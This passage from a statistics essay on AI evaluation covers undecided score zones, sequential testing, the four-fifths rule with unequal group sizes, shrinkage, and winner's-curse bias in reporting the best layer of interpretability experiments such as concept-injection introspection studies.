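Developers already use undecided zones, though not always statistical ones. On Anthropic's long virology tasks, a score below 50% rules out a concerning level of ability, a score above 80% indicates it, and a score in between calls for further evaluation. If a test had ten tasks, a model with a true rate of 80% would score below 50% less than 1% of the time. With a single threshold of "at least 80%", the same model would fall short 32% of the time. Anthropic reported the best of five attempts on one task and pass@5 on the other. A model that succeeds on only 28% of attempts can reach 80% on pass@5, so the thresholds flag models at lower success rates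 per attempt than the percentages suggest.

Google DeepMind uses the verdict "cannot rule out" for models that may have reached a critical level, and applies the same protections it would if they had. It initially could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but later analysis concluded that the model had not. In 2026, the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* added "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that may appear below the critical levels.

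### Further trials under a fixed rule

Running more trials to settle an undecided result introduces bias if the evaluator repeats only unwelcome results. Suppose a developer runs ten trials and clears the model if it has fewer than three successes. If it has three or more, the developer runs another ten and flags the model only if the total is at least five in 20. A model with a true success rate of 30% is then cleared 43% of the time, compared with 24% if the developer always ran all 20 trials. Retesting only the models that were cleared would instead produce too many false alarms.

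A rule set in advance can allow for early stopping. In the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the evaluator tracks the ratio of the results' probability under one true rate to their probability under another. Suppose the evaluator wants to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 10%. The ratio starts at 1, and each success multiplies it by 3 (30%/10%) and each failure by 7/9 (70%/90%). For error rates of about 5%, the evaluator raises the alarm when the ratio reaches 19 and clears the model when it falls to 1/19. If the first three results are all successes, the evaluator raises the alarm, and it takes 12 straight failures from the start to clear the model.

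This test needs roughly 20 to 25 trials on average if the true rate is 10% or 30%, while a fixed-length test with similar error rates needs about 40. It can take longer when the true rate is between 10% and 30%, so evaluators usually need to decide beforehand on a maximum number of trials and the verdict to give if they reach it. When missing a danger is the greater concern, that verdict should be "cannot rule out".

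Gekker and colleagues want evaluators to agree on thresholds while designing a test, because disputes are far more damaging once the results are in. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend registering the whole plan in advance, with restricted access if it contains dangerous details. Anthropic registered the thresholds for its virus trial beforehand, but it also called them highly conservative and said it might revise them. Revising them for future trials is reasonable, but revising a threshold of 2 after a result of 1.97 had just missed it would defeat the purpose of registering it.

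## What happens when groups of unequal size face the same threshold?

Evaluators often split their results by subject, language, applicant group or layer, then apply one threshold to every resulting group. These groups rarely have the same number of trials, and chance moves a small group's measured rate much further than a large group's. If the true rate is 50%, a group with ten trials has a 17% chance of a measured rate of 30% or less, while a group with 200 trials has practically no chance of a rate that low.

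### Small groups at both ends of a ranking

The standard deviation of an average of n observations is the standard deviation of a single observation divided by √n. The statistician Howard Wainer calls this de Moivre's equation and considers it the most dangerous equation because people who don't know it make such serious mistakes. His best-known example is kidney cancer in the United States. The counties with the lowest rates are mostly rural, and so are the counties with the highest rates. Rural counties have few inhabitants, so a difference of one or two cases can move them to either end of the list.

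The same thing happens in a benchmark. Suppose it covers 20 subjects, ten with 10 trials each and ten with 200, and a model's true rate is 50% in all of them. One of the 10-trial subjects will have the highest rate about 99% of the time, and one will have the lowest rate just as often. The top and bottom of the ranking therefore reflect the number of trials rather than the model's strengths and weaknesses. With only two trials in a subject, a model with a true rate of 50% scores 0% or 100% half the time.

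### The four-fifths rule

A well-known threshold for comparing groups comes from US employment law, in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 2024). If an employer hires half of the men who apply, the threshold for women is 40%.

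Suppose an employer has 200 applicants from one group and 10 from another, and each applicant has a 50% chance of selection. Let a be the number selected from the large group and b the number from the small one. The rule flags the small group if b/10 < 0.8 × a/200, or a > 25b. It flags the large group if a/200 < 0.8 × b/10, or a < 16b. What happens depends mostly on b:

- If b is 5, the rule almost never flags either group.
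- If b is 4, it flags the small group whenever a is above 100, which happens 47% of the time.
- If b is 6, it flags the large group whenever a is below 96, which happens 26% of the time.
- If b is 3 or less, or 7 or more, it nearly always flags one of the groups.

When these cases are weighted by the probability of each b, the rule has a 27% chance of flagging the small group and a 22% chance of flagging the large one. The employer therefore has a 49% chance of a flag even though the two groups have identical prospects. With 200 applicants in each group, the chance is under 3%.

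The table gives the chance of a false flag when one group has 200 applicants and both groups have the same true selection rate.

| Size of the other group | Both true rates 50% | Both true rates 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 71% |
| 50 | 16% | 63% |
| 100 | 7% | 54% |
| 200 | 3% | 45% |

The four-fifths rule is much less reliable when selection rates are low. If the higher group's rate is 50%, a gap of 10 points triggers a flag, but if it is 10%, a gap of 2 points is enough. With 200 applicants in each group, the standard deviation of the difference between the two rates falls only from 5 points when both true rates are 50% to 3 points when both are 10%. At a true rate of 10%, chance alone can therefore easily produce a gap that triggers the rule.

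These figures apply when each applicant's result is independent of the others. *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* instead assumes that the employer selects a predetermined number of people, and computes the exact probabilities of both a false flag and a missed difference. This assumption is often more realistic, because a job given to one applicant is no longer open to the rest. If the employer in the example must fill exactly 105 places from the 210 applicants, the chance of a false flag rises from 49% to 54%. Four selections from the group of ten then always trigger the rule, because the other 101 places go to the large group.

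### What the legal texts do about small numbers

Under the guidelines, a gap that exceeds the four-fifths limit may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, while a gap within the limit may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant. Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, the EEOC also permits evidence from a longer period, or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. So an employer with ten applicants a year from some group can combine several years of data, provided the procedure and the applicants have stayed much the same. An AI developer who combined results from successive versions of a model would often fail to meet that condition.

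New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring and promotion tools, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) derives criteria for conducting them. The city's rules let the auditor leave out of the ratio calculation any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. But the precision of a category's selection rate depends on the number of people in it, not on its share of the total. In an audit of 400 applicants, the auditor must include a category of eight, which is exactly 2%. In an audit of 100,000, the auditor may drop a category of 1,900, even though its selection rate would have a standard error of about one percentage point.

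In a June 9, 2026 opinion, the Justice Department concluded that the federal guidelines conflict with the civil rights statute and the Constitution, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes without any intent to discriminate. The EEOC has stopped enforcing claims of that kind, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). On October 16, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its guidelines, which probably include the four-fifths rule. Final action is projected for November 2026 and the change is projected to take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Existing obligations generally remain until then. Private plaintiffs can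 still sue over unequal outcomes under the statute itself, and some vendors' audits of AI hiring tools may still rely on the four-fifths rule.

### A ratio is not a significance test

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) object in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that AI fairness software has turned this rule of thumb into a general definition of discrimination. They point out that a ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and that courts give more weight to significance tests such as Fisher's exact test.

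If an employer selects 100 of 200 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from another, the ratio of the rates is 0.6, well below the 0.8 threshold. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.33. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.23 to 1.56, so the small group's true selection rate could be anywhere from about a quarter of the large group's to about one and a half times as high.

A significance test can't just replace the ratio, though, because on large samples it detects differences too small to matter. If 5,000 of 10,000 applicants succeed in one group and 4,850 of 10,000 in another, the p-value is about 0.03, but the ratio is 0.97. The p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference, while the ratio doesn't reflect the amount of data. An interval for the ratio avoids both problems because it shows the size of the difference and how uncertain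 the estimate is.

Watkins and colleagues also object that the ratio changes if the evaluator counts failures instead of successes, a problem that extends to AI evaluations unrelated to hiring. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of harmless requests in one language and 90% in another. The ratio is 0.95, well within the rule. Counted as refusals, the same results are 5% and 10%, and the ratio is 0.5. The software definition they criticise also compares every group with the majority group, whereas the guidelines use the group with the highest rate, which may be a minority.

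### When filtering makes the groups unequal

Groups that start out equal can become unequal when an evaluator discards some of the results. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's concept-injection experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, trying 821 concepts in every combination of layer and strength. Strong injections often make a model produce garbled or irrelevant text, so another model, Claude 3 Haiku, sorted the replies. The detection rates count only replies that were coherent or in which the model denied being able to introspect, so Claude 3 Haiku's judgement of coherence affects both the numerator and the denominator of each rate.

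Lederman and Mahowald then restricted the main results to injection strengths with at least 5% coherence at every layer and a detection rate of at least 25% at the best layer. For Llama, this left strengths 7 to 10 from a sweep of 3 to 11. The weaker injections produced too few detections, and at strength 11 coherence almost completely collapsed at late layers.

With 821 concepts, 5% coherence leaves about 41 coherent replies. If the true detection rate is 25%, the standard error is 6.8 points on 41 replies, compared with 1.5 on all 821. Suppose seven of eight layers have 800 usable replies each, the eighth has 41, and the true rate is 25% at all of them. The eighth layer will have the highest or lowest observed rate about three-quarters of the time. If all eight had the same number of replies, this would happen a quarter of the time.

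In a smaller experiment, the same 5% limit would leave too few replies to be useful. With Lindsey's 50 concepts, it would leave two or three. With three replies, one detection is enough to reach 25%, so a layer with a true detection rate of 10% would reach it 27% of the time, compared with about 0.2% of the time with 41 replies. The chance that at least one layer in a sweep reaches 25% is even higher.

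Filtering also changes what the rate measures. Suppose a model replies coherently to all 821 injections at one layer and detects 246 of them, or 30%. At another layer, it gives only 41 coherent replies and detects the injection in 25 of them, or 61%. The second layer's rate is twice as high, although it produced only a tenth as many detections. Lindsey avoids this by counting incoherent replies as failures. Lederman and Mahowald's filtering is defensible if the question is whether a model that can still answer also notices the injection, since garbled text is no evidence either way. But the model may stay coherent for different concepts at different layers, so a fairer comparison would use only the concepts with coherent replies at both.

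### Pooled and equally weighted averages

When groups have unequal denominators, their combined rate can also depend on how the evaluator combines them. Pooling all the trials gives large groups more weight, while averaging the groups' rates gives every group the same weight. The table shows invented results for two layers at two injection strengths, counting only coherent replies.

| | Weaker injection | Stronger injection | Pooled rate | Average of the two rates |
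|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 80 of 800 (10%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 30% | 30% |
| Layer B | 96 of 800 (12%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 14% | 36% |

Layer B has the higher rate at both strengths, but its pooled rate is less than half of layer A's, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Most of layer B's coherent replies come from the weaker injection, which is harder to detect, so the pooled rates reflect the mix of strengths as well as the difference between layers. Averaging each layer's two rates equally removes the effect of the mix, but it gives layer B's 40 replies at the stronger injection as much influence as its 800 at the weaker one. One more detection among the 40 would raise layer B's average by 1.25 percentage points, while one more among the 800 would raise it by 0.06.

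The main chart in Lederman and Mahowald shows rates averaged over strengths, so the results depend on how the rates were averaged. In their first experiment, they report a detection rate of 53.9% for Qwen at layer 30. Their second experiment compares the same condition with one in which the model appears to have already mentioned the concept. Without that apparent mention, the rates at layers 20 to 80 are at most 36.6%. A different denominator or a different way of averaging could explain the gap, but readers can't tell without the counts.

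The paper gives the total number of injection trials, 61,575 for Qwen and 26,272 for Llama, and plots the share of coherent replies by layer and strength. It also reports 2,915 coherent replies for one Qwen configuration, layer 35 at strength 6. If each of the 821 concepts was tried five times, that would be 71% of that configuration's trials. For the other configurations, readers have to estimate this denominator from the chart.

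The control groups produced no false positives in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, but with so few trials, the true false positive rates could be as high as 9.5% and 5.8%. The lowest detection rates at any layer were 3.6% for Qwen and 4.3% for Llama. These detection rates are above zero, as the paper reports, but there are too few control trials to show that they exceed the models' false positive rates. The small number of controls matters much less at layers with detection rates of 30% or more.

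Pooling is the right choice for estimating a whole population's rate if the groups' shares of the trials match their shares of that population, but it can hide differences between groups that matter for fairness. With 100 successes in 200 trials in one group and 3 in 10 in another, the pooled rate is 49.0%. If the small group had failed every time, the pooled rate would still be 47.6%, while the equally weighted average of the two groups' rates would fall from 40% to 25%. However, the equally weighted average has a standard error of 7.5 points on the observed data, more than twice the pooled rate's 3.4.

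### Minimum sizes and exact tests

The simplest remedy is to give no verdict on groups below a minimum size, but no single minimum suits every threshold. To keep the four-fifths rule's false flags below 5%, an evaluator would need about 160 trials in each of two equal groups if both true rates are 50%, and about 1,400 if both are 10%. The minimum should be a number of trials rather than a percentage. Requiring 100 coherent replies at each layer would mean 12% coherence with 821 concepts, and would rule out layer-by-layer comparisons with 50 concepts.

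A minimum group size may exclude the groups that most need attention. A model may give its worst answers in languages with little training data, and the test set may also contain very few questions in those languages. The evaluator can merge small groups, but good and poor results in different languages may then cancel out. It is better to publish the counts for every group and withhold only the verdict for groups below the minimum.

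Exact tests account for group size. For the groups of 200 and 10 with equal true rates of 50%, Fisher's test at the 5% level would wrongly find a difference only about 3% of the time, compared with 49% for the four-fifths rule. But Fisher's test has low power with so small a group. If the small group's true rate were 25%, half that of the large group, the test would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time, while the four-fifths rule would flag the small group about 84% of the time. When the large group has 100 successes in 200, the small group's rate is significantly lower only if it has at most one success in ten. A nonsignificant result with groups this small and unequal is therefore not evidence of equal treatment.

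If an evaluator runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing each test's 5% by 20, the Bonferroni correction, brings the overall risk back under 5%. With that correction, the group of ten would differ significantly from 100 successes in 200 trials only if all ten of its trials succeeded or all ten failed.

### Shrinkage towards the overall rate

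An evaluator can apply *shrinkage* to small groups instead of ignoring them. This means moving their rates towards the overall rate, with the smallest groups' rates moving furthest. In the *empirical Bayes* version, the evaluator uses the same data to estimate how much the groups really differ, and takes that estimate as a prior.

Suppose a model attempts 10 questions in each of many languages. Its average score is 50%, and the variance of the measured rates is 0.034. If the languages were all equally hard, chance alone would produce a variance of 0.5 × 0.5/10, or 0.025, so there seem to be some real differences. Let B be the variance of the true rates between languages and W the average variance of a single trial within a language. As with items and runs, B and W add up to 0.25, and the variance of the measured rates is

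B + W/10 = B + (0.25 − B)/10 = 0.034

This gives B = 0.01 and W = 0.24, so the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. If they follow a beta distribution, the shrunken estimate for a language with k successes in n trials is

(k + M × overall rate)/(n + M), where M = W/B = 24

The formula in effect adds 12 successes and 12 failures to every language's results. For a language with 9 successes in 10 trials, the rate falls from 90% to 21/34, or 62%. For a language with 110 successes in 200 trials, it falls only from 55% to 54.5%. The first language still ranks higher, but its lead shrinks from 35 points to about 7.

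On average, this makes the estimates much more accurate. The typical error falls from 15.5 points to 8.4 for languages with 10 trials, but only from 3.5 to 3.3 for those with 200. These figures assume that the evaluator knows B. With only a few languages, the estimate of B is very uncertain and may even be negative. Evaluators then usually set it to zero, which gives every language the same estimate.

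Shrinkage improves the estimates for the languages as a whole, but not necessarily for each one. A language with a true rate of 20% would have an average estimate of (2 + 12)/34, or 41%. Its ratio to a language at 50% would then be 0.82, just inside the four-fifths limit, even though the true ratio is 0.4. Shrinkage is therefore a poor basis for deciding that no group is at a serious disadvantage.

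The method also treats group size as unrelated to the true rate. If the model also learned least about the languages with few test questions, moving their rates towards the overall average will systematically make the model look better in those languages than it is. An evaluator who knows, for example, how much training data each language had can instead shrink each rate towards the average for similar languages. An unusually bad result will still look better than it does in the raw data, so the evaluator should publish the original counts next to the shrunken estimates.

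## How much does picking the best layer or configuration inflate its score?

When an evaluator tests many layers and reports the highest measured rate, that rate is usually too high. The winning layer may really be better than the others, but it probably also had good luck that won't carry over to new trials. *Selection bias*, also called the winner's curse, is the amount by which the winning rate tends to exceed the chosen layer's true rate.

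### The expected best of several rates

Suppose that m configurations all have the same true rate p, and that each gets n independent trials. Let F(j) be the probability that one configuration has at most j successes. The best count is at most j only if all m counts are, so it exceeds j with probability 1 − F(j)ᵐ. The mean of a count is the sum of its chances of exceeding 0, 1, 2 and so on, because a count of three, for example, exceeds exactly three of those numbers. Dividing by n turns the mean count into a rate:

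expected best rate = (1/n) × Σ [1 − F(j)ᵐ], summed from j = 0 to n − 1

The smallest example has two configurations, each with one trial and a true rate of 50%. The sum has a single term, 1 − 0.5², so the expected best rate is 75%.

Suppose 15 layers each have a true rate of 10% and are tested on 50 trials. The first five terms are practically 1, because the best layer almost always has at least five successes. The next six are 0.999, 0.980, 0.858, 0.591, 0.311 and 0.131, and the rest add about 0.07. The total is 8.94 successes out of 50, or 17.9%. An evaluator who reports only the best layer will report about 18% on average, even though every layer's true rate is 10%.

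The table gives the expected best rate when every configuration has a true rate of 10%.

| Configurations | 10 trials each | 50 trials each | 821 trials each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 21.6% | 15.1% | 11.2% |
| 15 | 28.6% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| 60 | 36.3% | 20.9% | 12.5% |

The last column uses the 821 concepts from Lederman and Mahowald's experiment. With that many trials, the bias from picking the best of 15 layers falls from 7.9 points to 1.9. The bias is large again at any layer where filtering out incoherent replies leaves only a few dozen trials.

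A simpler formula gives nearly the same results when the counts aren't too small:

selection bias ≈ c × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The factor c is the expected maximum of m standard normal variables. It is 0.56 for two configurations, 1.16 for five, 1.74 for 15 and 2.32 for 60. The bias therefore grows slowly with the number of configurations, and halving it takes four times as many trials.

The usual confidence interval doesn't correct for picking the best layer, because it only accounts for chance variation in the score of a layer chosen in advance. For 10 successes in 50 trials, the Wilson interval runs from 11% to 33% and excludes a true rate of 10%. A single layer with that true rate has ten or more successes in only 2.5% of evaluations, but the best of 15 such layers does so in 31% of sweeps.

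### Shared luck and real differences

The calculation assumes that the layers' errors are independent, but neighbouring layers often give similar results, partly because evaluators test them on the same items. An easy set of words that raises every layer's rate by five points doesn't change which layer scores highest, because the choice depends only on differences between layers.

If the errors of every pair of layers have correlation ρ, the bias is about √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. For 15 layers with 50 trials each, a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 7.9 points to about 5.6, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to about 3.5. If the layers instead form five groups of three, with identical results within each group, the sweep is equivalent to one over five layers, and the expected best rate is 15.1%.

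The bias also shrinks when one layer is truly better. Suppose one of the 15 layers has a true rate of 20% and the rest stay at 10%. The expected best observed rate is then 21.5%, only 1.5 points above the better layer's true rate. However, if the evaluator breaks ties at random, the better layer is chosen only about 63% of the time. The chosen layer's true rate therefore averages about 16.3%, and the selection bias is still about five points. If the better layer has a true rate of 30%, it is chosen about 96% of the time, and the bias falls below one point.

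A sweep with a clear winner therefore needs less correction than one where many layers have similar rates. If the layers around the winner also have high rates, and the rates fall gradually on both sides, the peak is probably real, though its exact position and height remain uncertain. A lone high rate among low neighbours could still be real, but chance is a more plausible explanation.

### Claude Opus 4.1 at its best layer

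Lindsey reports that Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named injected concepts in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. With 50 trials, that is about ten successes. Testing four injection strengths at each of, say, 15 layers would make 60 configurations. If all 60 had a true rate of 10%, the highest observed rate would average 20.9%, slightly more than Lindsey's result.

But the true rates were almost certainly not all equal. Performance peaked at one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and strengths 2 and 4 were roughly tied for best. Very weak injections often went unnoticed, and very strong ones often made the model incoherent. So only a few configurations had a serious chance of scoring highest. The table shows the true rate that would give an expected best score of 20% if a given number of configurations were equally good and the rest had no real chance of scoring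 highest.

| Equally good configurations | True rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 15 | 12% |
| 60 | 9% |

Two to four candidates seem most realistic, which would put the true rate at around 15% to 17%. This correction is smaller than the uncertainty from having only 50 trials.

A later test with a changed prompt supports a rate of this size. Lindsey suspected that injecting a concept might make the model more likely to mention it, and that claiming to detect a thought was the easiest way to do so. The new prompt told Opus 4.1 to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept whether or not it claimed to detect one. The detection rate was 18% (nine of 50 trials), with a Wilson interval from 10% to 31%.

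Lindsey's description of this test doesn't give the layer or strength he used. If he kept the settings that scored highest in the sweep, the 18% is close to a fresh measurement of that configuration, and a true rate of 9%, as in the last row of the table, would produce nine or more successes in 50 trials only 3% of the time. If he searched for the best setting again, the 18% is also the highest of several rates, so it is subject to the same selection bias. Even if he kept the original settings, 50 trials can't show whether the original 20% was a few points too high.

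The question's wording made a much larger difference than selection bias could. When asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" at the best layer and strength 2, Opus 4.1 gave only two replies out of 50 that suggested it had noticed the concept. The 20% rate therefore applies to one layer, one strength and a prompt that explains the experiment to the model.

### Is the rate too high, or is there no effect?

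Selection bias may have inflated Lindsey's rate, but it can't explain why there were any successes. If the true rate were zero in every configuration, the best measured rate would be zero too, however many configurations he tried. False alarms can't explain the successes either. Even if every configuration had a true success rate of 3%, the upper limit on the false-positive rate from his control trials, the chance that at least one of 60 configurations would reach ten successes in 50 trials would be about 1 in 8,000. A false alarm also wouldn't count as a success unless the model named the right concept.

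Two further results make it unlikely that the peak was a fluke. Lindsey kept the best layer and a strength of 2, then tested Opus 4.1 on five new lists of 50 names or words: famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs. Only a few of the words had appeared in the original list. The model had some successes in every category and did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

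The same layer scored highest in a different experiment, in which the model had to name an injected concept and copy out an unrelated sentence. If the top layer were determined only by chance, it would be the same in two independent sweeps over 15 layers one time in 15. The two experiments used the same concept vectors, so the match may partly reflect the layer at which those vectors represent concepts best, which would still be a real property of the layer.

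A more serious doubt is about what the successes mean. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* argues that an injection makes a model's usual "no" less certain, whatever the question, and that the injected vector then makes the concept's name more likely to appear in the rest of the reply. The post reports a replication on 14 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. In one test, the question named a concept, and the injected vector represented either that concept or a very different one. If the models could identify the injected concept, a matching vector should have pushed them further towards "yes", but no model showed a statistically significant difference. This objection doesn't depend on whether the 20% is accurate, so more trials at the best layer wouldn't answer it. However, the replication didn't test Claude models, so it can't settle how Opus 4.1 produced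 its answers.

If a model sometimes says "yes" without an injection, picking the best setting can create an apparent effect. The forum replication tested seven layers at five strengths, or 35 settings per model, and reports the peak rates alongside the false positive rate. Selection doesn't inflate the false positive rate, because control trials have no layer or strength to choose. Suppose a model says "yes" in 10% of trials, whether or not there is an injection. With 50 trials per setting, the best of 35 settings has an expected rate of 19.8%, while the expected control rate remains 10%. Subtracting the control rate from the peak rate would then give an apparent effect of nearly ten points, even though the injection does nothing.

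The replication also reports a stricter rate, which requires the correct concept as well as a "yes". Accidental successes should be much rarer by that measure, so its peak is better evidence of an effect.

Reporting an average over all settings avoids selection bias but can hide an effect that occurs in only a few of them. If a model succeeds in 20% of trials at one of 35 settings and never at the others, its average rate is 0.6%. The replication asked reversed questions, such as whether a trial was a control trial, and averaged the results over all seven layers and five strengths. A small average could still include a considerable effect at one layer.

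### Comparing models at their own best settings

Lindsey compared Claude models at the layer and strength where each one did best. This is reasonable because the models may process concepts at different depths, so a layer that suits one could be useless for another. But choosing each model's best result can inflate some models' scores more than others.

Suppose model A has a true rate of 20% at one layer and zero at 14 others, while model B has a true rate of 10% at all 15. An evaluator runs 50 trials at each layer and reports each model's highest observed rate. The expected reported rate is 20% for model A, whose other layers always score zero, and 17.9% for model B. The true rates at their best layers differ by ten points, but the expected reported rates differ by only about two. Comparing models at their best settings therefore favours models that perform about equally well at many layers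 and models for which the evaluator tried more settings.

In Lindsey's comparison, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 stood out with rates of about 20%. A model with a low rate at every layer could gain several percentage points from having its best layer picked, so the Opus models' true lead may be larger or smaller than the chart suggests. The order among the weaker models is less certain. With 50 trials, one success changes the rate by two percentage points, and Lindsey found no strong relationship between these models' scores and their general capability.

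In another of his experiments, Lindsey chose the baseline more cautiously. He forced models to answer with a random word, then asked whether they had meant to say it. Models usually said they hadn't, but less often if he had injected the matching concept beforehand. For each model, he reported the largest reduction in these denials over all layers and strengths, measured from the lower of two baselines, one without an injection and one with an unrelated concept. Using the lower baseline makes the reduction look smaller, which offsets only part of the selection bias. Choosing the lower of two equally good baselines lowers the result by about 0.56 standard deviations, while choosing the best of 60 configurations raises it by 2.3.

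### A layer chosen for its results

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can recover when an injection pushes them off topic. They asked a model to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability, while boosting an unrelated concept, such as body positions. A response counted as a recovery if the model openly started again ("wait, that's not right") and its last attempt scored higher than its first. Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.8% of 4,877 responses, and four smaller models recovered in less than 1%.

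McKenzie and colleagues chose layers partly based on their results. For Gemma-2-27B, they ran every experiment at two layers and kept the one with more recoveries. For Llama-3.3-70B, their tool for finding concepts came from layer 50, but they injected at layer 33 because that gave clearer recoveries. They acknowledge that choosing a layer "based on favorable outcomes could introduce bias", and note that they chose layer 33 before the main experiments on what causes the recoveries.

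Chance can explain little of the 3.8%. If the 4,877 responses were independent, the standard error would be about 0.27 points, and picking the better of two equally good layers would add about 0.15 points. Picking the best of 80 layers would add less than 0.7 points. The true standard error is somewhat larger because the responses share 38 prompts, but the bias would still be much too small to explain the gap between Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller models.

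The rate was measured at a favourable layer, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that. The model might recover much less often at layer 50. The comparison between models may also be uneven, because the injections were moved to 41% of the model's depth in Llama-3.3-70B but stayed at about 60% in three of the four smaller models. A smaller model might also recover more often at a different layer, and more responses at the same layers couldn't rule this out.

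McKenzie and colleagues did check another choice. They had used the 38 prompts to find 26 internal features associated with recovery, and switching these features off reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. The features might have suited only those prompts, so the team repeated the test on 20 new prompts about subjects such as biology and history. The recovery rate was 5.0%, and switching the features off reduced it by 30–45%, so the effect wasn't limited to the original prompts. But these tests don't measure how favourable layer 33 was.

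A smaller sweep in the same paper, with ten injection strengths and about 226 responses at each, is more vulnerable to chance. Recoveries peaked at 1.0%, or about two responses. If all ten strengths had a true rate of 0.35%, we would still expect the best observed rate to be about 1.0%. Two responses are too few to show which intermediate strength is best, although a peak somewhere in the middle is plausible because a weak injection leaves nothing to recover from and a very strong one produces gibberish.

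Selection matters much less for their result on prompts. They tried six added instructions to stay on topic and reported the one with the largest average improvement. With that instruction, Llama-3.3-70B started again in 31.7% of responses, up from 7.4%. Even with just 500 responses per instruction, picking the best of six equally good instructions would add less than three percentage points.

### A layer fixed in advance

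Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked whether the best direction for detecting a concept in a model's internal state is also the best one for changing the model's behaviour. They chose the layer in advance, at about 44% of the depth of each of three models, instead of choosing it by its results. They then checked that choice with a sweep over ten depths.

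For detection, the choice of layer hardly mattered. The AUROC for each model and concept varied by at most 0.04 across layers from three-eighths of the depth upwards. In the first version of the sweep, Sadeghi and Becker chose the best direction at each layer on the same data they used to report its AUROC, which biases the AUROC upwards at every layer. They then chose the directions on one half of the held-out data and reported results on the other. The AUROC at the layer fixed in advance was within 0.006 of the best layer's in every case, with the largest gap for judging the truth of answers with the Qwen model (0.961 at layer 14 and 0.967 at layer 16).

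This second version removes the bias from choosing the direction, but not the bias from picking the best layer, because it still uses the highest AUROC on the reported half. Chance could account for most or all of the 0.006 gap. The published interval for layer 14 implies a standard error of about 0.004, or 0.005 on half the data. If the seven layers from three-eighths of the depth upwards were equally good and had independent errors, the best would exceed a typical layer by about 0.007 on average. The expected gap is smaller than that because every layer processed the same texts, so their errors are correlated. Even if the gap is not due to chance, it is too small to matter in practice.

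For steering, the layer mattered much more. In the Llama model, one standard direction increased the true answer's log-likelihood lead over the best false answer by 0.333 at the fixed layer. The increase was 0.455 at layer 10 and 0.011 at layer 28, although the injection's side effects also differed between layers. Fixing a layer in advance protects a result from selection bias, but it can understate the method's best performance.

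The same sweep shows an example of the winner's curse. At each of two late layers of the Gemma model, Sadeghi and Becker chose the direction that most favoured true answers on one half of the data. On the other half, the chosen directions reduced true answers' lead by 0.022 and 0.028, while the standard direction, which was not selected this way, increased it by 0.027 and 0.030. Truthfulness was very hard to steer at these layers, so small differences between directions on the first half predicted results on the second poorly. For sentiment, where the effects were larger, the directions chosen on one half were still 27% to 56% more effective than the standard one on the other half at the main layer.

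### Choosing among versions of a model

The same arithmetic applies when a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score. If 20 versions each have a true rate of 50% on a 100-question test, the expected best score is about 59%. A rival that tests only one, equally good model would score 50% on average and seem about nine points worse.

In reality the versions probably differ, so picking the best one also improves the model. Let the versions' true rates have a standard deviation of s points around their average, and let each score have a standard error of e points. If both are roughly normal, then

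expected best score = average + c × √(s² + e²)

expected true rate of the chosen version = average + c × s²/√(s² + e²)

With 20 versions, c is 1.87. If s is 3 points and the test has 100 questions, which makes e 5 points, the expected best score is 60.9%, but the chosen version's expected true rate is 52.9%. Selection raises the expected true rate by about three points and the expected score by about 11. With 1,000 questions, the expected score is 56.3% and the expected true rate is 55.0%. A larger test reduces the exaggeration and helps the developer find a better version.

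On a public leaderboard, developers that can privately test more versions have an advantage over those that submit only one, even if everyone faces the same questions or voters. Part of this advantage is legitimate, because testing more versions can lead to a better product, but part is selection bias, which exaggerates the chosen version's score. The bias shrinks if the leaderboard keeps collecting results after the release. If a version is chosen based on 1,000 votes and then receives 9,000 new ones, its combined score retains only a tenth of the original bias.

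Picking the best model as well as the best setting inflates the score further. The forum replication covered 14 models with 35 settings each, or 490 combinations. If each combination had 50 trials and a true rate of 10%, the highest observed rate among one model's settings would average 19.8%, while the highest in the whole study would average 24.7%. The best model's result at its best setting therefore needs a larger correction than it would if that model were the only one tested.

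## How should the best layer or configuration be reported?

An evaluator can report a best layer honestly as long as its score doesn't come from the same results used to choose it. Several methods meet this condition, each with drawbacks, and some suit certain kinds of claim better than others. Most of the examples below use a sweep over 15 layers with 50 trials each, where the highest measured rate averages about 18% even if every layer's true rate is 10%.

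### Fixing the layer in advance

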